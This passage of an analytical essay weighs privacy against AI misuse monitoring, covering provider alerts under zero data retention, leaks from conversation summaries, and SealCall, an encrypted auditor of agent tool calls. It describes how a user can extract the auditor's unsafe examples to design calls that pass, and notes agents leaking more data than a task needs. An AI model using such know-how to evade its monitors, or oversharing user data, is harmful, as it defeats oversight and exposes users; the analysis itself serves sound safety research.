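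In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that Anthropic, at the time, wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

That memory creates a privacy risk. Under plain ZDR, the provider deletes the prompts and nobody else has to store them. OpenAI says customers who combine ZDR with PSP must set up storage for the prompts. If the operator of the clinic user's app is such a customer, it has to store text it might otherwise have deleted, and a court or an intruder could obtain that text. The preservation order in the New York Times case did not affect ZDR customers because there were no logs to preserve.

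凤凰网科技 overstates what both systems do when it describes them as a move from promising not to look at data to being unable to see it. They change who stores and reviews the text, but by themselves they don't stop the host's machines from processing it in readable form. OpenAI's Private Inference, which the company offers alongside PSP and is still testing, is meant to prevent that.

OpenAI also keeps some exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). If it detects potential CSAM in an image, it keeps the image for manual review. After giving notice, it can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read the flagged content. These exceptions are narrow and reasonable, but OpenAI decides when to use the second.

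Sending flags to the customer works well if the customer wants to catch the culprit. A bank will probably investigate a trader whose account shows signs of a cyberattack. If the customer is the culprit, the flag goes to the culprit. This may explain why Anthropic hasn't extended its system to everyone. The 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its most capable models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Individuals like the clinic user, who have no compliance department, therefore get less privacy than banks.

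### What alerts and summaries reveal

An alert contains much less than a prompt, but it can still do harm. Serious misuse is rare, so most alerts will probably be false alarms, as with the classifiers that guess the topic of encrypted traffic. A person who reads the flagged text can dismiss most false alarms quickly. If the provider's staff can't read it, an innocent user has to rely on the customer's reviewers or give up her privacy to clear her name.

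Companies can also study summaries of many conversations to learn how people use their models. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that such summaries can leak information about individuals. One general weakness is that an attacker can add conversations of their own. Suppose a system reports a topic only if at least ten conversations mention it. An attacker who wants to know whether a particular person has asked about a rare illness can submit nine conversations about it. If the topic appears in the summary, somebody else has asked about it too, and if the illness is rare enough, the attacker can guess who. Adding random noise to the counts makes this harder but also makes the summaries less accurate.

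Green's government scenario also applies to alerts. A detector inside a protected machine reads everything and sends a short message to the company. Somebody could make it report tax fraud or political dissent just by changing the list of things it looks for, and the hardware would protect the new version just as well. Users could insist on a published, attested detector, but publishing it would help attackers avoid it.

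Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, is more optimistic. *Improving Safety with Privacy* argues that encryption, protected hardware and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access to data. They also give outsiders guarantees that are easier to audit than a written policy. Tetali lists trust boundaries, appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates matter most for Green's scenario, because changing the list would be a software update.

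### Auditing an agent's tool calls under encryption

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, propose a check in which even the checking company's computers can't read the text. An outside auditor examines each tool call before the agent makes it. Ordinarily, the auditor would need to see the user's instructions, the call and the history. Their system, SealCall, keeps these encrypted:

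1. Trusted software on the user's side, called the controller, condenses the instructions, the proposed call and the relevant history into a list of numbers.
2. It encrypts the list with CKKS, the homomorphic scheme that encrypted language models use, and sends it to the auditor.
3. The auditor compares it with encrypted lists that represent known unsafe calls, and returns the encrypted similarity scores.
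4. The controller decrypts the scores. If the highest one is above a threshold, it blocks the call. Otherwise it lets the call through, provided that nothing has changed since the check.

In a toy version with two numbers per list, the proposed call is (0.6, 0.8) and the unsafe examples are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products gives scores of 0.6 and 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the controller blocks the call because it closely resembles the second example.

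SealCall got an F1 score of 0.84 on 1,252 proposed tool calls. If it missed unsafe calls as often as it blocked harmless ones, it would miss 16% of the unsafe calls, and 16% of the calls it blocked would be harmless. Encryption didn't cause these errors, since the encrypted and unencrypted versions made the same decision in all 760 comparisons. With 256 numbers per list and 16 unsafe examples, scoring a call takes 0.176 seconds, so an agent run with 100 tool calls would spend about 18 seconds on scoring. Encrypting this small calculation is far more practical than encrypting the whole model.

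The confidentiality guarantee assumes the auditor follows the protocol. The auditor's examples also need protection from users. A user who submits a list with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else learns the number in that position for every unsafe example. Repeating this for each position reveals all the examples, which an attacker could use to design calls that pass. Luo and colleagues accept this risk because they trust the controller.

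This trust also means that SealCall can't replace the providers' checks. It protects a user from her own agent, but a criminal who controls the controller could let every call through.

But in Green's dinner example, the auditor could stop the agent from sending thirty facts to a search engine, provided it is independent of the agent's designer and its examples include calls that give away too much. The cryptography only makes it safe to use an outside auditor. The decision to block still depends on an imperfect statistical test, so this wouldn't be the cryptographic protection that Green says is impossible.

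### Evidence and trust

More evidence could settle some of the premises in these disputes. Others are about how a company, a customer or a government will behave, so a user has to judge whom to trust.

| Premise | Kind | What supports or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Private inference keeps the host out | Mostly empirical | Proofs for encrypted inference. For protected hardware, good against ordinary staff and doubtful against a host that attacks its own machines |
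| Agents send out more than a task needs | Empirical | Benchmarks show it clearly, though they exaggerate how often it happens |
| Some misuse is visible only across conversations | Empirical | Plausible examples from the providers, whose records outsiders can't inspect |
| The search operator is a greater danger than the host | Mixed | The host sees more text, but Green thinks the search operator has more to gain |
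| A designer won't use its agent to collect data | Trust | Published instructions help, but training can hide the behaviour |
| A provider won't widen what its detector reports | Trust | Attestation can reveal a change only if somebody checks each update |
| A customer will act on flags about its own staff | Trust | Regulated firms have legal reasons to, and others may not |
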